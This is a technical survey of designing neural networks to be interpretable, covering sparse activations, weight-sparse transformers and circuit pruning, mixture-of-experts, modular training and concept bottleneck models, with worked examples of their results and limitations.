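A model that used x · exp(x), where no neuron's activation depends on any other's, would behave identically to one that uses the softmax. The softmax changes the activations a researcher sees before the LayerNorm, but the only competition between neurons that affects the model's answers comes from the LayerNorm.

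Elhage and colleagues still thought SoLU was an improvement, since it let them understand many neurons in the early layers for the first time. But they warned that a researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss the hidden features and believe nothing was left to explain. They later lost confidence in their measure too, because an architecture can make a neuron's strongest activations easier to interpret without making the neuron monosemantic.

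### Why cross-entropy can favour mixed neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that Anthropic's interpretability team later tried much stricter limits, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no two directions are ever added together, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation is based on cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on. For each token, this loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has a different correct next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or does not.

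If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty in that quarter of cases, and its loss is zero. In the other three quarters, it spreads its prediction over three tokens, and its loss is ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2. The table also gives the squared error for the same predictions, summed over the four tokens.

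| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower cross-entropy, although there is no superposition. The advantage grows with the number of features. If the neuron fires on a fraction p of the inputs, it lowers the cross-entropy by

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

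which is largest at p = ½. With 100 equally common features, a neuron for one of them lowers the loss by 0.06, while a neuron that fires on any of 50 lowers it by 0.69.

Under squared error, the two arrangements do equally well in this example, and Bricken and colleagues note that the monosemantic one can have lower error when some features matter more than others. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so limiting their active features does not cause the same problem. The team concluded that building sparsity into the model was "more fundamentally non-viable" and turned to dictionary learning, a way to search for a sparse set of feature directions in a model after training. Sparse autoencoders are a simple form of dictionary learning.

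The example shows a pressure that exists when neurons are scarce. With four neurons firing one at a time, each feature could have its own neuron, and the cross-entropy would be zero. The argument therefore counts against sparse layers with fewer neurons than useful features, but it doesn't settle what happens in much wider layers.

### Keeping only the K largest activations

Researchers can use chess to test width and sparsity together, because the board provides a known list of features to look for. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on written records of chess games. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that best predicted it, as measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Models with MLP layers 16 times as wide as their input reached an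 average of 0.53. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model with MLP layers four times as wide as their input reached 0.45, with about the same total number of parameters. Some of the gain may come from having more neurons to choose from. Limiting the number of active neurons usually raised the score further, but the strictest limits did not always give the best score.

The simplest limit, TopK, keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi and Inaba (2025) built it into chosen layers of a transformer. They wanted to remove the ambiguity that arises when a sparse autoencoder fails to find a concept, since the autoencoder may have missed it or the model may not represent it.

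The most systematic test is by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*. Their MLP layers compute

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where V_in and V_out are matrices of weights. SoLU leaves suppressed activations small but not zero, so a later step can enlarge them. TopK sets them to exactly zero, and no rescaling can bring them back.

They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories. Each MLP layer had 256 × M neurons, with M doubling from 1 to 64. K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Most of the analysis concerns the model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and eight of them fire on each token.

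To score each neuron, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of it, then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the average score over 100 neurons from each model.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 |
| No limit, M = 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 1,024 | 0.605 |
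| No limit, M = 32 (same width) | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| K = 8, M = 32 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Increasing width alone helped a little, but limiting how many neurons can fire helped far more. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as verbs of planning, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story.

Like similar scores, this one is less informative about weak activations. It also evaluates each neuron separately, although cross-entropy encourages a network to store information in combinations of neurons. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two neurons. The first firing alone means "dog", the second alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Someone who studied either neuron alone would find two unrelated meanings, or find one and miss the other.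 A limit of eight active neurons out of 8,192 still allows about 5 × 10²⁶ combinations, which leaves ample room for codes of this kind.

The post proposes looking for such codes by testing whether units that often fire together do so more than their separate firing rates would predict. But this test would produce false positives, because monosemantic neurons for correlated features also fire together more often than chance.

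### Dead neurons and the price in width

A neuron that never ranks among the top K receives no gradient, so it cannot improve and stays inactive. To reduce the number of these dead neurons, Korznikov and colleagues checked every 1,000 steps for neurons that almost never fired and gave them new random weights. At M = 32 and K = 8, 3.5% of neurons were still dead at the end of training. At M = 64, 22.9% were dead, so doubling the width less than doubled the number of working neurons. Loosening the limit to K = 16 lowered the dead share only to 15.7%.

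Across the 35 models, the loss on new text roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this, M^0.038 has to grow by the same factor, so M must be multiplied by

8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3.

By this law, a network with an eighth as many active neurons needs 2.3 times as many neurons in total to predict equally well.

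The 2.3 is only a rough figure, and could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.0 at the ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents. Small errors in the fit also matter because the loss depends so weakly on width. The law gives a loss of 1.441 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. Making up that difference would take 1.6 times the width, according to the law. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the loss varies from run to run.

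The figure also compares two sparse networks, and matching an ordinary network takes more neurons. The main sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the 1,024 in the model without a limit that had the same loss. It must also compute the inputs of all 8,192 before it can select the eight that can fire.

### Small circuits with spare routes

Korznikov and colleagues then searched for the circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When they set every neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero, the probability was still 96% of its original value. Some neurons in the circuit responded to words such as "for" and "something", one responded to a character's hunger, and others promoted verbs. Forcing the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely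 and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but deleting those three left 90% of the probability in place, and deleting the best 20 still left 62%. Other neurons evidently supported the same answer, so the three-neuron circuit is far from a complete explanation of the prediction.

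Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for their models without a firing limit, so it is hard to say how much the sparsity contributed. The much larger circuit that Arora and colleagues found for matching verbs to subjects in an ordinary model isn't a suitable comparison, because it covers a whole type of sentence, while the 12 neurons cover one prompt.

A model with known units is also useful for testing other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one sparse layer, using the correct number of features and K. The directions it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.46 with the true ones, where 1 means identical. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. So a tool trained to reconstruct a layer's output may not recover the vectors that make it up, even when that output is a sum of eight known vectors.

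### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model for a more realistic version of the toy experiments on superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could fire, to produce the same outputs as the 8,192 neurons of one sparse layer. The normalised squared error was 0.078.

They then measured which neurons were active together in the two layers. When a sparse neuron fired, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity in the dense layer. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. The two figures are consistent, since there are eight sparse neurons for every dense one, and 20 × 8 = 160. One dense neuron responded to a mix of words for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the word "again" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

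The mixing had some order. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share dense neurons. A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons mixed into it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

This shows how features learned from real text, in a layer where nearly every neuron seemed to have one meaning, become mixed when they have to fit into fewer neurons. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model is a compressed version of some sparse one, because the dense layer was trained by copying, with a squared-error loss, rather than by predicting words.

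### Experts as units

Mixture-of-experts models are already sparse, to save computation. They split an MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Yang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a single very wide layer in which the neurons of every unchosen expert are set to zero. But nothing limits how many neurons fire inside a chosen expert, so features can still mix. Their design uses ReLU in the experts and routes each token to the experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons.

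Researchers disagree about whether ordinary routing separates features. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, divided the 20 dimensions of a toy model among 4, 10 or 20 experts and found less superposition as the number of experts grew. The undivided model had a lower loss, although the gap narrowed with more experts. They call features "monosemantic" when the features overlap less, a weaker property than having one feature per neuron.

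*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared 12 language models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts, by predicting each of 58 concepts from a few neurons. A single neuron was often almost enough in the mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually required several. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time.

This is good evidence that some neuron tracks each concept closely, but weaker evidence that the neuron tracks nothing else. A neuron that fires on both LaTeX code and French poetry would predict LaTeX perfectly in a sample with no French poetry. Each expert's probes also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, which excluded many inputs that might have revealed a second meaning. Herbst and colleagues report only the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so their results are weak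 evidence about a typical expert.

They conclude that whole experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), however, studied six models in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* and concluded that single experts remain polysemantic. In their view, the clear meaning lies in the sequence of experts that a token passes through. A colon, for example, takes different paths in a time of day, before a list and in Python code. In one model, tokens meaning "overseas" in English and Chinese shared a path through nine layers.

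Each of those layers has 32 experts, which gives about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible paths, so tokens that share a path are likely to be alike in some respect. More importantly, they were alike in meaning. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens using only the part of the activations that the router can read, ten tokens from a group included 4.3 different ones on average. When they used the part that the router cannot read, the average was 1.1, so those groups mostly repeated a single token. However, a path is harder to use than a monosemantic neuron because a reader has to follow nine choices to learn one meaning.

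Another approach is to use so many experts that each can be narrow. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a design with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing them separately would take far too much memory, so one version stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and treats each pairing as an expert. The largest model of this version averaged 50.3% on eight benchmarks, and a version that divides the experts differently averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a dense model of similar size.

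Deleting a group of specialised experts mainly affected performance in their specialty. In a version trained on code, removing the experts that specialised in one programming language lowered the success rate in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, and in the other languages by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model had no specialised experts by a similar test of specialisation on school and university subjects.

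These deletions show that Park and colleagues can separate broad areas of knowledge, but not that single experts are monosemantic. The published examples of single experts are mixed. Separate experts respond to "Bay" as a place and to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But the expert labelled "Bay Areas" responds most strongly to "Water" in "San Diego County Water Authority", and the one labelled "Chemical Compounds" also responds to a product called "Formula F2". *Interpretable by Construction*, which builds on Monet, lists the monosemanticity of single experts among the things still to be demonstrated.

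## Setting most of the weights to zero

Another approach sets most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Limiting how many neurons fire does not remove connections, so every neuron in Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model still has a weight for each of its inputs.

This means that spreading a feature over several neurons uses up more of the limited connections. Suppose three neurons in the next layer each use the brightness of a disc. In the tidy code, one neuron outputs brightness, so this takes three connections. The mixed code takes six, because each of the three neurons has to compute (p − q)/√2 from two inputs. A feature spread over k neurons requires k connections to every neuron that uses it. When connections are scarce, a network can lower its task loss by concentrating the feature in one neuron and using the freed connections elsewhere.

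A limit on connections favours the features that need the fewest connections, though, and these may not be the ones a person would name. In the earlier case where the network had to output the sum and difference of brightness and size, the limit would favour the mixed code, which needs two connections instead of four.

Sparse weights also remove a problem caused by superposition. When feature directions overlap, a weight that usefully links two features also links unrelated ones. These accidental links are called interference weights. Leo Gao's forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes their absence as the big advantage of sparse weights, and the expense of training as the "terrible cost".

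### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They still computed gradients for every weight, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough to displace another.

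The researchers started with a dense network and gradually tightened the limit on nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. To reduce the number of dead neurons, they kept at least four nonzero weights in each neuron. They also limited activations mildly, keeping the largest quarter. One component stayed dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based on the latest token alone, so that the sparse weights did not have to store which pairs of tokens are common.

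OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a bet on training a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Without the extra neurons, features would still have to share neurons.

### Searching for circuits with learned masks

In each of the 20 test tasks, the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

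A circuit consists of nodes connected by edges, which are nonzero weights. The nodes include neurons, the channels inside attention layers, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a channel.

To find a small circuit, Gao and colleagues gave every node an adjustable number, called a mask, and kept the node only if its mask was positive. They then trained the masks, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

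L = L_task + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. They usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted general code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

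Drori repeated the comparison on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models for two of three tasks. On the third, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was modest. A pruned circuit for choosing pronouns was also misleading. In the intact model, one attention head picked out the character's name, but the pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. It still gave the right answer because the remaining nodes barely activated on anything except names.

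Another test used sentences with two names, in which the pronoun had to match the first. All the sentences used for pruning paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

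Drori's circuits came from a variant of the search that sets removed nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. When all the nodes are removed at once, the search can choose removals whose effects cancel out, so a comment on the post suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead. Until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful method, the figure of 16 is evidence that sparse models contain smaller sufficient circuits, but not that they use smaller circuits when they run normally. Better evidence comes from the circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand, which took about a day's work each.

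### Closing a string

The simplest circuit chooses the closing quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, and its central step is an attention head, the part of an attention layer that copies information between tokens. For each earlier token j, the head computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. For the current token, it computes a query q. The head then gives token j the weight

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

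and outputs Σ aⱼvⱼ. A token whose key matches the query therefore contributes most of the output.

One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark and serves as the head's key. Another neuron in that layer is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, and serves as the value. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The sign of the copied number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

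As an invented example, suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of 148/168, or about 0.88, so the head outputs about 0.88 for a double mark and −0.88 for a single one.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. With so few connections, a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. One node in the circuit kept its meaning across general Python code, where it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example, and other nodes were less consistent.

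### Counting brackets by averaging

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It works in three steps:

1. The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention channel combines them into a signal that detects opening brackets.
2. An attention head with nearly constant queries and keys gives every token about the same weight, so it outputs the average of this signal over the text so far. The model uses that average as its measure of nesting depth.
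3. A second head compares the measure with a threshold. Its attention formula has an extra constant in the denominator, so its output stays near zero unless the measure is large. A large output makes the model predict two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. The measure is proportional to b/n, where b is the number of opening brackets and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when b/n is above 0.07. Among 20 tokens, two brackets give 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so the model gets both cases right. Among 40 tokens, two brackets also give 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close a nested list with a single bracket.

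Gao and colleagues found this failure in the intact model when they made nested lists longer, and the errors followed the decline in the depth channel. They also predicted that stray opening brackets before a list would raise the average, and they made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting stray brackets in a code comment before it.

These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's size. If the circuit were an artifact of pruning, it would be unlikely to predict new mistakes in the intact model. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. This may be because they use a similar average, but there could be another reason.

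The researchers simplified the circuit to seven nodes and four edges, partly by hand. They removed a later attention layer that repeated and amplified the depth signal, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They caution that rescaling can hide superposition, although it probably did not here. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. Finding this circuit without knowing the task would be difficult.

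A third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly understandable. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

### Capability, width and the price of training

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model has more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron, so its features have less need to share neurons. It was still difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits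 larger.

Some mixing remained in the sparse models. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, since sparse autoencoders have millions of features and the sparse models had only thousands of channels. They also think a little superposition across small groups of nodes may always be useful.

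A node can have a single meaning and still be hard to explain. The depth channel distinguishes three levels of nesting by the size of its activation, so a description of when it is active would miss much of what it represents. To see how often size matters, the researchers replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two fixed values. The circuits still worked on many tasks. The replacement worked better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the trend for circuit size. Perhaps a network with few connections has to send more information through each one.

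Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Zeros save little work on current hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip does this at about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for other arithmetic. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower arithmetic units. The gradients also remain dense during training.

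Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could close it, because wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. They do not expect weight-sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones. People disagree about whether that rules out the approach.

### Bridges to a dense model

Even if the most capable models have to be dense, a sparse model could help explain them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

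The sparse model learns to predict code as usual, but three more terms in the loss tie it to the dense model. One penalises errors in how the bridges translate activations. The other two penalise differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that switch models partway through. One of these two terms covers hybrids that start in the dense model and finish in the sparse one, and the other covers the reverse. With L places to switch there are about 2^L possible hybrids, so the researchers use only those that switch once.

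Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the channels of the sparse model. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the sparse model also shows how these features produce one another, through a small set of connections between them.

The researchers tested a bridge between two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense, on code containing a double-quoted string. They found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and calculated the change that would make it indicate a single quote instead. When they translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, that model became much more likely to predict a single quote at the end of the string. In a second test, they altered a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to predict a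 colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

The results show that the bridge finds directions in the dense model that affect its output as expected, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps as the sparse one. Two models can agree at every layer boundary and still compute the next layer's activations differently. Both tests also used tasks chosen to be simple.

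### Explaining individual weights

A circuit explains what a few weights do on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across the whole range of training text.

They set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a rule for recognising them. For example, a rule might be that the current token is "import" or "from". Let CE₀ be the model's normal loss and CE∅ its loss without the weight. The researchers then restored the weight only where the rule applied, which gave a loss of CE_f, and calculated

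recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/(CE∅ − CE₀).

A recovery of 1 means that the weight's whole effect occurs where the rule applies. The inverse is the same quantity calculated with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule had a recovery of at least 0.75, had an inverse of at most 0.25, and applied to no more than half of all tokens. Without the last condition, a rule that applied to every token would pass for every weight.

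The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. To pass the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten more text samples had to reliably exceed the threshold.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
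| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models, both from Drori's experiments, make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Under the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times the share of interpretable weights. The sparse models' weights were still more interpretable when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, so the advantage isn't due only to sparse models having many more weights with large effects, which are easier to measure.

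The ranking is more informative than the absolute rates, which changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules. Most rules only checked for particular tokens, and none kept track of a state such as being inside an unfinished string, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that these rules could not express. Even a successful rule only describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

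The study concludes that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the zeros, which make up about 99% of the weights in the Python model. Of the nonzero weights, which are the only ones that affect the model's output, 85% failed the strictest test.

Individual weights can reveal distinctions that a description of the whole neuron misses. One neuron in the Python model seemed to respond to numbers in general, but its nine nonzero input weights had separate rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

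### Penalising connections between groups

Earlier researchers tried to control where connections go instead of how many there are. They wanted modular networks, in which neurons form groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them, so that a person could study one group at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured this with the normalised cut. For each group, it takes the share of the group's total connection weight that leads outside, and it adds up these shares over all the groups:

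n-cut = Σ (weight leaving group i)/(total weight attached to group i)

They divided networks into 12 groups, so an n-cut of 0 would mean complete separation and 12 would mean that every connection links different groups. To check whether a low n-cut reflected learned structure, they shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again.

Trained image classifiers were often more modular than their shuffled versions. Learning seems to matter for this, because in an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), networks trained on random images were no more modular than shuffled ones, even after pruning.

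Searching over all possible groupings during training would be impractical, so Filan and colleagues penalised certain eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights. These eigenvalues are small when a network divides easily into separate parts, and they have a gradient. The table gives averages over ten small networks of each kind, trained to read handwritten digits. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

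| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| With penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| With pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| With penalty and pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but shuffling the weights lowered it further. The penalty apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than it organised them into groups. With both the penalty and pruning, seven of the ten networks were more modular than all 50 of their shuffled versions, but accuracy fell by nearly four percentage points. The n-cut was still 5.51, which means that on average 46% of a group's connection weight led outside it.

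A method that needed less computation assigned neurons to ten groups before training and made the initial weights stronger within groups than between them. In networks with fully connected layers, this increased modularity without reducing accuracy. Neither method succeeded in convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images at the time.

### Making long connections expensive

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed an idea from brains, where a long connection takes up space and energy. They gave every neuron a position on a map of the network and trained with the loss

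L = L_task + λ Σ |w| × (length of the connection),

with a similar charge for biases. If all lengths were equal, this would be an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. Making longer connections cost more encourages neurons that work together to sit close together.

Gradient descent often left long connections in place, so the method also occasionally swapped the positions of two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections. A swap does not change the network's output but can shorten the connections.

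The structure was often visible in a drawing of the finished network. When one output depended on two of the four inputs and another depended on the other two, the network split into two separate parts. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three formula-fitting tasks, the loss rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11 but remained small.

Seeing a network's modules did not always explain how they worked together. A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three visible modules, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but if all three modules voted for the right answer, the remaining two would still be a majority. Noise of about one millionth in the starting weights also led to clearly different connections in the later layers. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor, most within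 minutes, and the researchers did not know whether the method would work at a larger scale.

### Modules in a language model

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure and applied it to the language model GPT-2 small. They divided the inputs and outputs of each chosen weight matrix into clusters in advance and rewarded the network for a high value of

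C = (sum of squared weights within clusters)/(sum of all squared weights).

The choice of clusters made little difference, so the clusters were equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. With random weights, C is about 1/k for k clusters. In an ordinary image classifier, searching for the best two clusters gave a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters.

After fine-tuning GPT-2 with four clusters, the researchers switched off some of them and tested the model's predictions. The model could make most of its correct predictions with one or two clusters. A model fine-tuned without the reward needed three or four for a large share of the same predictions. In an image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Another specialised in ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

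Clusters can interact more than a high C suggests. Suppose there are four equal clusters, with weights of size 1 within them and 0.1 between them. C is then 0.97 because it uses squared weights, but the weights between clusters still make up 23% of the sum of absolute values. Many small weights can together carry a feature from one cluster to another.

Golechha and colleagues also found smaller circuits in their modular image classifier. They measured a circuit's size as a share of all the model's weights. Training had already pushed most of the weights between clusters towards zero, so some of the reduction comes directly from the reward. The reward doesn't limit connections within a cluster, so a cluster for trucks can mix wheels, windows and roads in the same neurons as much as an ordinary network does.

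## Tying neurons to labelled concepts, and how other information leaks in

Limiting connections or activity can concentrate each feature in one neuron, but training still determines which features those are, and people may have no names for them. In concept bottleneck models, people choose the features in advance by labelling concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built these models from ordinary image classifiers. They gave one layer exactly one neuron per labelled concept and trained each neuron to predict its concept. The later layers compute the answer from these predictions alone.

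One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken something else for a bone spur can correct the bone-spur neuron's score and let the later layers recompute the grade. This correction, called an intervention, works as intended only if the score reflects bone spurs alone. Any information in the score beyond what the label accounts for is called leakage.

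### Three ways to train the bottleneck

Let g be the part of the model that turns an input x into concept scores, and f the part that turns the scores into an answer. Each training example comes with concept labels c and a correct answer y. L_concept measures errors in the concepts, and L_task measures errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- Independent: g minimises L_concept(g(x), c), and f minimises L_task(f(c), y). Here f learns from the true labels and receives g's predictions only after training.
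- Sequential: g trains in the same way first, and then f minimises L_task(f(g(x)), y) while g stays fixed.
- Joint: g and f together minimise L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_concept(g(x), c).

With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. Only joint training lets the task loss change the concept scores.

The second task was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table's concept errors for the ordinary network come from linear probes fitted after training.

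| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network, and correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

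The bird task is unusually suitable for a bottleneck because of its labels. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote so that all birds of a species share the same attributes, and the attributes together nearly determine the species. Their X-ray experiments gave an early warning of leakage. When they trained a joint model with λ = 0.01 and replaced all its concept scores with the true values, its error went up slightly, so the later layers had evidently learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts.

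### How one score can carry a second message

Suppose two grades are equally likely when a bone spur is present, and the X-ray shows which one is right but the concept labels don't. If the model gives every bone spur a score of 0.9, it has to guess between the grades, and its task loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It could instead output 0.9 for one grade and 0.6 for the other. Concept accuracy would stay the same, because both scores are above 0.5 and count as "present". But f can map the two scores to different grades, so the task loss can fall to zero.

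With cross-entropy, the concept loss for a bone spur is −ln of its score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.6 gives 0.51. Using 0.6 instead of 0.9 in half the cases therefore raises the weighted concept loss by about 0.20λ. The trick still lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 3.4.

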